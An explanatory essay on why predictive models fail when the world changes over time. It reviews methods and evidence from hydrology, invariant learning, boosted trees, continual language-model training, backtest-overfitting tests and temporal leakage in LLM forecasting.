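Suppose a month with 100 mm of rain used to produce 20 units of river flow but now produces 10. Any fixed prediction based on rainfall alone must be wrong by at least 5 units in one of the two eras, for a squared error of at least 25. Neither more data nor a more flexible model can reduce this minimum, because the same rainfall leads to different flows in the two eras. Adding a second input, such as the groundwater level, could remove the error by helping the model distinguish the two situations.

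The same is true in the two-era example. Let c be a recorded condition that equals 0 in era A and 1 in era B, and let the model use θ = 1 + 2c. Its loss is then zero in both eras. The model is still fixed, because the numbers 1 and 2 never change. Recording which homes have insulation did the same for the electricity company's rule.

However, two eras cannot show which condition matters. If era A was the 1960s and era B the 2010s, the price of bread would separate them as well as the groundwater level does. Even if the analyst knows the right condition, a straight line always fits two eras perfectly, so the analyst needs a third era to test the line. With p conditions that are constant within each era, the analyst needs p + 1 eras to estimate their effects and more to check them, no matter how many daily records each era contains.

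Data from many places can help, provided the condition has a similar effect in each. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, trained models on data from hundreds of Australian catchments for 1989–2008 and tested them on 2011–2019. HBV is a conventional model that tracks water in a few stores. CaRT is another simple model, and CaRT+ adds more detailed processes, including variables that hold no water but affect how water moves. The LSTM is a recurrent neural network that carries information about past weather from day to day. The table gives the simulated flow divided by the observed flow in the median catchment. Dry years are those with rainfall in the lowest quarter for 1980–2019.

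| Model | All test years | Dry years |
|---|---|---|
| HBV | 1.45 | 2.49 |
| CaRT | 1.16 | 1.59 |
| CaRT+ | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| LSTM | **0.99** | **1.07** |

HBV predicted two and a half times the true flow in dry years, while the LSTM's predictions were only 7% too high without any refitting for drought. HBV's stores also carry some memory of past weather, but to predict well in drought, a model's memory must track the conditions that change the response to rain. In American catchments, Xia removed groups of processes from CaRT+ one at a time and found that those governing evaporation, including plants' demand for water and their use of groundwater, mattered most. The same processes may explain the improvement in Australia.

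These models' training years included most of the Millennium Drought, so the conditions in the dry test years were not entirely new. The models also remained less accurate in dry years by another measure, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the observed flow. It fell from 0.76 to 0.52 for the LSTM and from 0.78 to 0.45 for CaRT+. Part of the drop may be because flow usually varies less in dry years, so the same error lowers the efficiency more.

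### When the conditions are missing

A fixed model cannot adjust to a condition its inputs do not reveal. Zhang, Fowler and Peel (2025), in *Can conceptual rainfall-runoff models capture multi-annual storage dynamics?*, point out that groundwater in many Victorian wells fell year after year during the Millennium Drought. The river models in use mainly represented seasonal or shorter changes and left out these slow declines, so a model like this treats the tenth year of a drought much like the first.

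Xia's tests include similar failures. On a chalk stream in the south of England, both CaRT models overestimated the late-winter rise in flow, possibly because the rise depended on an aquifer's level, which was not among the inputs. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, which Xia had left out of training, water drains into an aquifer before it reaches the gauge. CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the true flow there and the LSTM 1.5 times. The catchment's recorded features did not show this loss, and because CaRT+ conserves water, it had to count the lost water as river flow.

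Analysts sometimes use the date as a proxy for unrecorded conditions. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* found that adding a specially encoded timestamp made models more accurate on later data, especially those that predict from similar past records. The date is useful for predicting recurring patterns, because data from past Januaries helps predict the next one. It is less useful for predicting lasting change, because a model trained on data up to 2010 has no examples from 2020 and can only extend the trend it found in earlier years.

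## Does training for stability make a predictor last?

An analyst who cannot record every condition that matters may still try to train a model so that it lasts. Some methods keep only the patterns that held in every past era. Others build in known scientific relations or keep updating the model as new data arrive. Each method relies on an assumption about what will stay the same.

### A cause and a consequence

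Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation, which searches for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every era. Their motivating example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand, the classifier can do well by using the colour of the ground, but it will then mislabel a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country and 90% in pictures from another. An analyst who keeps the two sets apart can see that the link between cows and grass varies while the shape of a cow does not, and so has a reason to discard the background.

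A numerical example from the same paper shows how much this can reduce accuracy. One input, x₁, helps cause the outcome y, and the other, x₂, is a consequence of y. If y is a disease, x₁ could be a patient's exposure and x₂ a medical test result.

- x₁ = noise with variance v
- y = x₁ + noise with variance v
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

The variance v is 10 in one era and 20 in another. A regression on x₁ alone has a slope of 1 in both eras. A regression on both inputs gives x₂ a weight of v/(v + 1), which is 0.91 in the first era and 0.95 in the second, so that relation is not stable. The table shows the expected squared error of both rules in these two eras and in an invented third era, in which v is 10 but the test is broken and always reads zero.

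| Rule | Era with v = 10 | Era with v = 20 | Era with a broken test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 10 | 20 | **10** |
| Both inputs, fitted to the first two eras | **0.92** | **0.96** | 18.8 |

The stable rule's error is more than ten times the other rule's until the test breaks, and about half the other rule's afterwards. If v stays at 10, the stable rule has a lower average error only if the test is broken in more than half of future eras. If the test could fail more badly, for example by reading a million, the stable rule would be justified even if failure were much less likely.

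To train a model this way, the analyst adds a penalty to the loss R_e(f) of the rule f in each era e, and minimises the sum over eras of

R_e(f) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w·f) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that era. If it would, the model weights the features too lightly or too heavily for that era. The penalty is zero only when no such rescaling would help in any era, and λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up for stability.

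For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a rule that is stable in the training eras is also stable in new ones, under assumptions about how eras can differ. If there are d inputs and the model keeps r separate combinations of them, the proof requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different eras. With ten inputs and one combination, that is at least 20 eras, but a fifty-year record split into decades has only five. Two eras were often enough in their experiments. They do not prove a similar result for nonlinear models.

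Invariant risk minimisation has done less well on data that changed naturally over time. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared it with ordinary training on all past data, using yearbook portraits, news headlines, titles of scientific papers and satellite images. It was less accurate on later data in all four cases, by 1.1 to 3.4 percentage points, and it was also less accurate in the worst later period. Training for the worst era also did worse than ordinary training in all four cases. However, two of the four results for invariant risk minimisation are identical, down to the standard deviations, to those listed for an unrelated method, which suggests a copying error. The other two, for headlines and satellite images, show losses of 1.1 and 2.3 points. The comparison also used only one value of λ.

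### Comparing the direction of each training step

In *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) apply a similar idea to each step of training. They imagine two second-hand books of chess puzzles. In one, a previous owner has drawn arrows showing the right moves, and in the other, someone has written down the solutions. A student could solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and notes, but would need to know chess to solve those in a third, unmarked book.

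A neural network learns by repeatedly calculating a gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss. Ordinary training averages the gradients over all records, so the network can learn a shortcut that works in only one era. The AND-mask, a method from Parascandolo and colleagues, calculates a separate gradient for each era and changes a parameter only if its gradient has the same sign in enough of them. With ten eras and a threshold of 0.6, for example, at least eight signs must match. When the researchers gave a standard collection of photographs random labels, the mask kept the network from memorising them, because the labels followed no shared pattern that it could learn.

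Matching signs are weak evidence when there are few eras. If a parameter captures nothing real, its gradient is equally likely to be positive or negative in each era. The chance that all the signs match is then 1 in 2 with two eras, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. *SAND-mask* (2021) uses a toy example to show that a mask with a strict threshold can also create "dead zones", where the signs conflict and training stalls before reaching a good solution.

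### Splitting a decision tree era by era

*Era Splitting* (DeLise, 2024) adapted these ideas to boosted decision trees, which many analysts prefer for data in tables. A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's debt is above a certain level, and predicts the average outcome in each final group. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

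Each question splits a group of records in two. The ordinary rule tries every input and every threshold and picks the split that reduces the squared error most. If the n outcomes in a group add up to S, and those in the left and right parts add up to S_L and S_R, the split reduces the total squared error by

S_L²/n_L + S_R²/n_R − S²/n.

The formula leaves out a constant factor and a penalty that DeLise includes. Here is DeLise's example of four records from two eras, with the signs of the outcomes reversed for simplicity.

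| Record | Era | Input A | Input B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | First | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Second | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary rule splits input A between 2 and 3, which reduces the squared error by 3²/2 + 7²/2 − 10²/4 = 4. Splitting input B between 2 and 3 would reduce it by only 1. But the split on A only separates the two eras. If A keeps rising, as a price index might, every record in the next era will fall on the same side, so the split won't distinguish between them.

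The era-wise rule applies the formula to each era separately and averages the results. It excludes any split that leaves one side empty in some era, so the only split left here is the one on B between 2 and 3. That split reduces the error by 1² + 2² − 3²/2 = 0.5 in the first era and by 3² + 4² − 7²/2 = 0.5 in the second. DeLise also lets the analyst move from the average towards the minimum over the eras, which turns the rule into a worst-era objective for each split.

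Averaging the error reduction across eras can still favour a split that works in opposite directions in different eras. If records 3 and 4 swapped outcomes, the split on B would still reduce the error by 0.5 in each era, but a high B would go with a high outcome in the first era and a low one in the second. DeLise's directional rule therefore scores each era only by which side of the split has the higher average outcome, +1 for the left and −1 for the right, and takes the absolute value of the average score. The split on B scores 1 with the original data and 0 after the swap. Because the rule ignores the size of the difference, a split with a tiny difference in the same direction in every era scores higher than one with a large difference that reverses in a single era.

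Both rules also prevent a tree from learning about conditions that occurred only once. If interest rates rose above 10% in only one era, the tree cannot split on whether rates are above 10%, however many records that era contains.

### From simulated short-cuts to stock returns

DeLise tested the three rules on two simulated tasks and two real ones. The table gives the best test result for each rule.

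| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Era-wise | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sine waves (simulated) | Squared error | 1.79 | **1.71** | 1.75 |
| Changing short-cuts (simulated) | Accuracy | 52% | 88% | **96%** |
| Tumours in images from a new hospital | Accuracy | 60% | 65% | **78%** |
| Stock returns | Correlation | 0.0236 | 0.0203 | **0.0265** |

Parascandolo and colleagues designed the short-cut task. Two of its 18 inputs form a spiral pattern that predicts the outcome in every era, and the other 16 contain an easier pattern that shifts between eras and becomes noise in the test. According to DeLise, a neural network trained with the AND-mask reached 98% on this task. The methods assume that the data contain a pattern that holds in every era, and this task was built to include one. These scores therefore show that the methods can work, but not how often real records contain such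 a pattern.

The stock data come from Numerai, a hedge fund that runs a forecasting tournament. Numerai also partly funded DeLise's research through an internship in 2023. The data cover more than 1,060 weeks, with over 5,000 stocks in an average week, and DeLise used 244 of the inputs. The task is to predict how each stock will perform over the next 20 trading days. DeLise divided the record into five stretches of about four years, used the first four as training eras and tested on the last.

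The directional rule raised the correlation by 12%, and the era-wise rule lowered it. In a separate comparison with a benchmark model that tournament participants often use, the directional rule scored 0.0271 and the ordinary rule 0.0261, a gain of 4%. These gains are uncertain because they come from a single test period. The figures in the table are also the best of at least 15 settings for each rule, chosen by test score, so they partly reflect luck.

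Four training eras are also very few for a rule that relies on matching directions. A split with no real value has a one-in-eight chance of pointing the same way in all four, so about 30 of 244 worthless inputs could look consistent. Using more, shorter eras would make chance agreement rarer, but each added era makes training slower. DeLise estimates that using each week as an era could take 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

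In all four experiments, the new rules fitted the training data less closely than the ordinary one. Their gains might therefore come partly from less overfitting rather than from finding patterns that last. DeLise tried each rule with the same range of other settings, including smaller trees, so reduced overfitting probably doesn't fully explain the large gain on the hospital images.

### How a pattern can hold in every past era and still fail

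Arjovsky and colleagues built a test from handwritten digits that shows what these methods need. A model must predict whether a digit is below 5, but the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a rule based on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test set.

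The gap between 80% and 90% is the only sign that colour is unreliable. If colour had matched the label 90% of the time in both training sets, it would have looked as stable as shape and more accurate. Invariant risk minimisation would then have kept it, and the model would have failed the test. The same could happen with school portraits if boys had short hair in every decade of the training data and fashions changed only afterwards.

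Dividing the record more finely does not help if the same conditions held throughout. Arjovsky and colleagues note that random subsets of a single dataset are useless as eras because they all follow the same distribution. Dividing the data by an arbitrary variable can even create misleading patterns or hide a stable one.

Using only the causes of an outcome as predictors does not fully protect a model either. The theory assumes that the average outcome for given direct causes never changes. During Victoria's Millennium Drought, that assumption failed for models that predict river flow from rainfall. In financial markets, a signal may work in every past era because few investors know about it. McLean and Pontiff found that returns fell after publication, and data from earlier periods would not have shown that fall.

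### Known structure and a warmer climate

Physical laws are a better candidate for what stays the same. However the climate changes, the water that enters a catchment must flow out, evaporate or remain in storage. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested whether building such laws into a model helps it last. They trained models on data from 1960–1990 for 918 catchments in and around the Alps, and tested them on data from 2000–2023. The later period was 1.4°C warmer in the median catchment, and the five warmest years in each catchment were 2.0°C warmer.

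They compared an LSTM, which learns from data alone; HBV, which tracks stores of water and here had 14 adjustable parameters; and a hybrid of the two. Xia also tested the first two types of model. The hybrid ran 16 versions of HBV side by side and used an LSTM to set their parameters. Two of those parameters, which govern runoff and evaporation, could change every day.

Bohl and colleagues scored each catchment with models that had not trained on it, even for 1960–1990, so a fall in accuracy between the two periods is not simply the result of a model memorising its training rivers. For HBV, which hydrologists normally fit to one river at a time, they averaged simulations that used parameters from the ten most similar catchments. They also ran a version fitted to each river's own record. The table shows the median Kling–Gupta efficiency, for which 1 is perfect, and the median loss per catchment,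 which can differ slightly from the difference between the medians.

| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years | Loss, 2000–2023 | Loss, warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | **0.76** | **0.71** | **0.69** | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.72 | 0.70 | **0.69** | **0.02** | 0.03 |
| HBV, parameters from similar rivers | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | **0.02** | **0.02** |
| HBV, fitted to the same river | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

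The LSTM was the most accurate model but not the most stable. It lost more than twice as much accuracy as the hybrid in 2000–2023, but it was more accurate to begin with, and even in the warmest years the hybrid only matched it. HBV with borrowed parameters lost the least accuracy but was by far the least accurate. By the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score based on squared error, the LSTM still did better than the hybrid in the warmer period (0.75 versus 0.71).

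The best model for simulating daily flow may not be the best for estimating how much flow will change. Average flow fell by 4.6% between the two periods. HBV simulated a fall of 5.0%, the hybrid 7.6% and the LSTM 8.5%. In the five warmest years, flow was 9.4% lower than in 1960–1990. The hybrid was closest, with a fall of 10.1%, while HBV simulated 7.4% and the LSTM 12.6%. If the LSTM also overestimates the effects of further warming, its projections for the end of the century could be too dry even though its daily simulations are good today.

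The experiment does not prove that physical structure caused the hybrid's stability. The researchers let the hybrid set its constant parameters separately for each period from that period's weather, so it could adjust to the warmer climate without new river data. HBV fitted to each river has the same kind of physical structure, but its score fell as much as the LSTM's. Part of that drop is probably ordinary overfitting, because HBV's score for 1960–1990 comes from the data the researchers used to fit it.

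The advantage also disappeared where snow made up more than 30% of precipitation. All three kinds of model lost similar amounts of accuracy in those catchments, and the LSTM was the most accurate in every period. In 2000–2023 it underestimated average flow there by 7%, compared with 14% for the hybrid and 24% for HBV. Bohl and colleagues suggest that the cause may be faulty inputs, because gauges tend to catch too little snow. An LSTM can learn to correct for the missing snow, but a model that conserves water cannot. A physical law therefore helps a model only to the extent that the measurements and the model's other equations are right.

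### Averaging and extrapolating past models

Madaan and colleagues tested whether a model's past parameters can help predict the future. Suppose an electricity company refits its model every decade and finds that households use 3 extra units a day for each degree below 15 in the first fit, 2.5 in the second and 2 in the third. It could average the three values and use 2.5, keep the latest value of 2, or continue the trend to 1.5. The average is best if old habits return, the latest value if the change has stopped, and the trend if insulation continues to spread at the same rate.

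The researchers applied these options to neural networks with up to 770 million parameters. They trained each network on one period after another, starting each time from the parameters it had reached in the previous period, and tested it on later periods without further training. The tasks were the four from their comparison with invariant risk minimisation, plus predicting the text of news articles and summarising them. The baseline was the latest model. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the next 3 to 10 years.

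| Method | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | **92.6** | **70.6** | **47.3** | 32.3 |
| Average of past parameters | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolated parameters | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| One model trained on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | **32.8** |

Averaging and extrapolation both did worse than the latest model on all four tasks. The exact figure for satellite images, 12.5%, is doubtful because the researchers report a higher score, 14.7%, for the same method's worst period.

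Shrinking the latest model's parameters helped slightly on the news tasks. Multiplying all the parameters of the smaller network by about 0.96 reduced its perplexity when summarising news two years ahead from 7.66 to 7.59. A perplexity of 7.66 means the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 7.66 equally likely words. Madaan and colleagues suggest that shrinking the parameters makes the model less overconfident. It made almost no difference on the other four tasks.

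Extrapolation probably fails because a network can represent the same relation with many different sets of parameters. For example, swapping two units in a network, with all their connections, changes many parameters but none of the predictions. In a simulation where the true coefficients followed a smooth curve, extrapolation worked for a linear regression but not for a neural network. The results on real data are therefore a good reason not to extrapolate large networks, but they are weak evidence about a small linear model with steady drift. Madaan and colleagues attribute earlier reports of success in extrapolating language models to the use of data from the future.

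The latest model is a strong baseline partly because its parameters still reflect earlier data. In the test on news text, networks that started each month from the previous month's parameters predicted later months better than networks that restarted each month from the same pretrained model.

### Updating a language model with old text mixed in

A model that trains only on new data may gradually lose what it learned from old data. Developers can limit this forgetting with replay, mixing older records into each update. The largest test over a long period is *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which used 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. The researchers trained language models with up to 3 billion parameters at length on the first month, then updated them once for each later month.

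For comparison, Li and colleagues trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs about two years apart, each on all the text available up to its cutoff. This took 2.6 times as much computation as the longest series of monthly updates. The table shows the average percentage difference in perplexity from a model trained on text from the whole period. Lower is better, and the percentages are converted from the logarithmic differences in the paper.

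| Training method | Older months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, new text only | +8.5% | **−1.1%** | **+15.6%** |
| Monthly updates, half old text | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| The same, with smaller training steps over time | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| New model about every two years | **−0.3%** | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Replay removed almost all the forgetting, and monthly updates with replay did at least about as well as regular retraining in every column. However, the retrained models were at a disadvantage because, beyond the amount of text used in the first month's training, each had trained on only about a third as much text by a given date as the continually updated model. When the updated models also received less text, those with replay still had a perplexity about 2.5% above the comparison model's on older months.

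Models trained only on new text, without replay, had the lowest perplexity on future months, although the differences were small. Replay is therefore mainly useful for a model that must still handle old material, such as a question about a law from 2014.

The effect on future text depended on how quickly the subject changed. When half the training text was old, perplexity on future documents was 2.4% lower for answers to mathematics questions and 2.1% lower for the manual of NumPy, a long-established programming library. It was 1.6% higher for answers on a programming forum and 1.4% higher for the manual of PyTorch, a library released in 2016. Old web pages contain much useful mathematics, but those from before PyTorch's release contain nothing about it. The best share of old text therefore varies by subject, for much the same reason that the best training window varies by series.

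Newer methods vary which old records they replay, or how many. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, borrowed a flashcard schedule in which poorly remembered items return sooner. They updated a model with 3 billion parameters on recent changes to Wikipedia and tested it on questions about older versions of the site. Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 43.0% with new text only and to 46.2% with randomly chosen old text, but rose to 51.6% with the schedule. A smaller model scored 54.3% before the update and 11.7%, 25.2% and 49.0% after it, in the same order. If the questions had the usual four options, guessing would score 25%, so the fall to 11.7% may mean that the smaller model often failed to give a usable answer, as well as forgetting facts. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, increased the amount of replay as forgetting appeared, but they tested this on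 legal and German text, not on change over time. Both methods aim to preserve old knowledge, and neither experiment measures accuracy on text written after the last update.

### When outcomes arrive too late

A language model can learn from new text as soon as someone publishes it, because the text contains the words the model learns to predict. Most outcomes take longer to observe. The Numerai targets cover 20 trading days, so the newest complete record is always about four weeks old. That delay matters little if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes over years.

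Updating corrects a model slowly when the outcome takes ten years to observe. A doctor who estimates in 2026 whether patients will survive until 2036 can train a model only on patients seen by 2016. If a new treatment in 2017 changed the relation between symptoms and survival, the first complete ten-year records to reflect it will arrive in 2027. Until then, refitting the model every month would not reveal the change. Updating cannot help with a single forecast that nobody can check before acting on it, such as the river flow that a new dam must handle in 2080.

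Madaan and colleagues distinguish their tests from online learning, in which a model predicts, receives the outcome and updates before the next prediction. Online learning methods can recover from a change after a few errors. When outcomes arrive too late for such updates, an analyst has to rely on assumptions about the future, such as stable patterns, physical laws or the direction of a trend.

The analyst can still update some parts of a model. New inputs arrive without delay, so they can reveal covariate shift, and they are enough to correct for label shift under the conditions that Lipton and colleagues describe. Early outcomes can also help: the doctor could refit the model each year to one-year survival and use older records to relate that to ten-year survival. But this assumes that the relationship between the two has not changed. A treatment that delays most deaths by two years would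 sharply raise one-year survival but hardly affect ten-year survival.

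## How much can a test on past eras say about the future?

Fifty years of daily records contain more than 18,000 rows, which an analyst might divide into only six eras. With so many rows, the analyst can measure precisely how well a model did in each era, but has only six examples for judging how well it will do in the next one.

### Six eras are six observations

Suppose an analyst measures how much more accurate a new model is than an existing one in each era. The true gain varies between eras with a standard deviation of τ, and each of the n records in an era adds noise with a standard deviation of s. Over E independent eras, the average gain has a standard error (its typical error as an estimate of the long-run gain) of

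√(τ²/E + s²/(nE)).

More records reduce only the second term. The table assumes six eras, τ = 0.03 and s = 0.5.

| Records per era | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.024 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 |

The standard error cannot fall below 0.03/√6, or about 0.012, no matter how many records each era holds. Distinguishing a gain of 0.01 from zero requires a standard error of about 0.005, which would take 36 eras, or 360 years if each era lasts a decade.

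Even these figures are optimistic. Six values give a poor estimate of how much the gain varies, so a 95% interval extends about 2.6 standard errors (0.031) on each side instead of 2. The eras also may not be independent. If the gains in any two eras had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be 0.017, the same as for three independent eras. Cutting each era into ten shorter ones would add little information, because the pieces would be strongly correlated.

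The next era will also differ from the average. Even if the analyst knew that the long-run gain was exactly 0.02, the new model would still do worse than the old one in about a quarter of eras, assuming the gains followed a normal distribution.

### Correcting for the number of models tried

Choosing among many models makes six eras even less informative. The best of 100 independent models with no real advantage should still show a gain of about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.03, as with the 100 worthless trading rules earlier. To pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, the best of 100 would need a gain of about 0.040, compared with about 0.020 for a single model.

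White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, describes data snooping as using the same data more than once to choose or judge models. It is practically unavoidable with time series, because there is usually only one history to study. White's test, the reality check, asks whether the best model beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain:

1. Record every model's gain over the benchmark in each period, and note the highest average.
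2. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of periods at random, with repeats, and use the same blocks for all the models.
3. Subtract each model's original average gain from its average in the artificial history, so that no model has a real advantage, and note the highest result.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the artificial maximum exceeds the real one.

Because all the models share the same blocks, the test accounts for how similar they are. Its correction ranges from almost none for a hundred near-copies of one model to the full amount for a hundred unrelated models.

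The test assumes that the analyst includes every model tried, which is difficult when other researchers have searched the same record for decades, as they have with predictors of the stock market. It also assumes that the gains follow a stable distribution over time, so it corrects for luck but not for changes in the world. It needs many blocks, because redrawing six eras can produce only 462 different combinations and understates the standard error by about 9%. The original version also treats the error from estimating each model's parameters as negligible. *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions* (Corradi and Swanson, 2011) reviews ways to relax that assumption.

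*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) estimates how often the model that did best in one part of a record would have done poorly in another. According to the documentation of fynance's *pbo* function, the analyst cuts the record into equal blocks, such as 16, and considers every way of dividing them into two halves. For each division, the analyst picks the model that did best in one half and finds its rank in the other. The probability of overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen model ranks in the bottom half of the models.

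For example, suppose model A beats model B by 6, 2 and 1 points in three eras and loses by 3 points in the fourth. There are six ways to choose the two eras used to select a model. In four of them, the selected model does worse than its rival in the other two eras, so the estimated probability of this happening is 67%. Model A is ahead by 1.5 points on average, but most of that lead comes from one era.

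Sixteen blocks can be divided in 12,870 ways, but every division reuses the same 16 pieces of history. The method also uses later blocks to select models that are then tested on earlier ones, so it measures consistency across known eras rather than forecasting accuracy. Like White's test, it depends on a full list of the models tried.

### Do recent scores predict better than long averages?

Both corrections treat every era as equally informative about the next one. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested whether, for language models, recent results are more informative than older ones.

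They first measured how quickly web text changes. They trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's text in three large collections, which together cover 2013 to 2025. They then tested every model on every year and measured its excess loss compared with the model trained on the test year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test data, and it grew faster when models predicted later years than when they predicted earlier ones. The amount of training text cannot explain this difference, because every model received 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A likely reason is that people in 2020 still wrote about 2014, so a model trained on text from 2020 also learns about 2014.

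Part of the change comes from how people collected the text. In 2017 Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in them doubled or tripled. A model's loss on later text therefore reflects changes in the archive as well as in how people write.

Thomas and colleagues ran the main test on 13 open-weight models. They ran six of these again in a mode that reasons at length before answering, and counted those runs as separate models, for a total of 19. They scored all 19 on 12 dated datasets covering various periods between 1999 and 2025, with tasks such as classifying patents, matching citations to court cases and rating software vulnerabilities. For each model and dataset, they predicted the next year's or month's score from the earlier ones. The table gives the average error of these predictions in percentage points.

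| Forecast | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Chronos-2 | **1.94** | **1.34** |

Chronos-2 is a general forecasting model that other researchers had trained on many time series. Its error was 37% lower than the pooled average's for the next year and 38% lower for the next month. Repeating the latest score gave an error 35% lower for the next year but only 20% lower for the next month. A single month's score is noisier than a full year's, so smoothing over several months helped, just as a longer training window reduces estimation variance.

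The difference was larger on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The pooled average was off by 15.5 points and the latest month's score by 8.5, a reduction of 45%. Some models may have seen the older problems in training, which would have raised their early scores. The reduction was still 39% when the comparison used only months after each model's training data ended.

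Old scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On a dataset of scientific paper titles, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 test years, but Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode was best in 10 of them. Across the 12 datasets, the time-aware forecasts roughly halved the share of yearly choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

But a better forecast of each model's score does not guarantee a better choice of model. The latest month's score was a more accurate forecast than the pooled average, but choosing by it identified the best model less often. Most of its advantage came from errors that all the models shared, for instance when a month's questions were unusually hard. Once the researchers removed the shared part, its advantage shrank from 20% to 3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23%. An analyst who only wants to choose a model should forecast the differences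 between models rather than each score separately.

Recent scores were also useful for deciding how much history to train on. The researchers compared models trained on all past web text with models trained on only the last five years. The five-year models usually predicted the next year's general web text and medical abstracts better, but had no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv. Choosing by the latest year's score gave the better option 97% of the time. For general web text, choosing by a score from five years earlier did so only 51% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers suggest sampling old text less often as it ages rather than discarding it.

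These results are strong evidence against pooling scores from many years to predict the next one, but they come from retrospective tests. Qwen3, for example, did not exist in 2015, so its score on 2015 data partly reflects later training on text about that year. The 228 combinations of model and dataset are also far from independent, because there are only 12 datasets and the models' errors tend to be correlated.

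### Averaging over eras when old regimes return

In Thomas and colleagues' data, scores became steadily less informative with age, as they would under gradual drift. If old regimes returned often, some older scores would be more informative than newer ones.

Suppose a model scores 80 in calm eras and 60 in turbulent ones, and both kinds are equally common in the long run. Let p be the chance that the next era is the same kind as the present one. Using the latest score as the forecast for the next era gives an average error of 20(1 − p) points, while forecasting the long-run average of 70 always gives an error of 10. The latest score is the better forecast when p is above 1/2. Under squared error, p has to be above 3/4, because squaring gives more weight to the occasional 20-point miss.

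An analyst who can estimate p should forecast 80p + 60(1 − p) after a calm era. This forecast uses the old turbulent scores without assuming that turbulence is as likely as calm, and it requires a separate score for each kind of era. An analyst who will use the same model for thirty years also needs the average over eras and the worst-era score, because both kinds of era will probably occur in that time. The latest score is most useful to someone who can replace the model next year.

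### A language model may have read the outcome

The training text of a language model from 2025 includes accounts of the 2008 financial crisis. If an analyst asks the model to forecast share prices from the news of early 2008, it may recall the crash instead of predicting it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this can happen even if the training text does not contain the test question, because any text written after the forecast date can carry information about the outcome.

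Language models remember past market data well. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made very large errors for later dates. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

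A weak memory of past outcomes can distort a test almost as much as a perfect one. Suppose a model with no memory of an event gives it a 40% chance, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a weak memory moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, if memory moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error.

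Common safeguards do not reliably prevent a model from recalling past outcomes instead of forecasting them. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. For economic figures and share prices, it counted only the facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. For interest-rate decisions, it gave increases, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight, so always answering "unchanged" would score only a third. Guessing would score about 27% overall. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. When it was told to answer as if on a past date, its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1% but its accuracy hardly changed, so an analyst who relied on those claims would have mistaken recall for forecasting.

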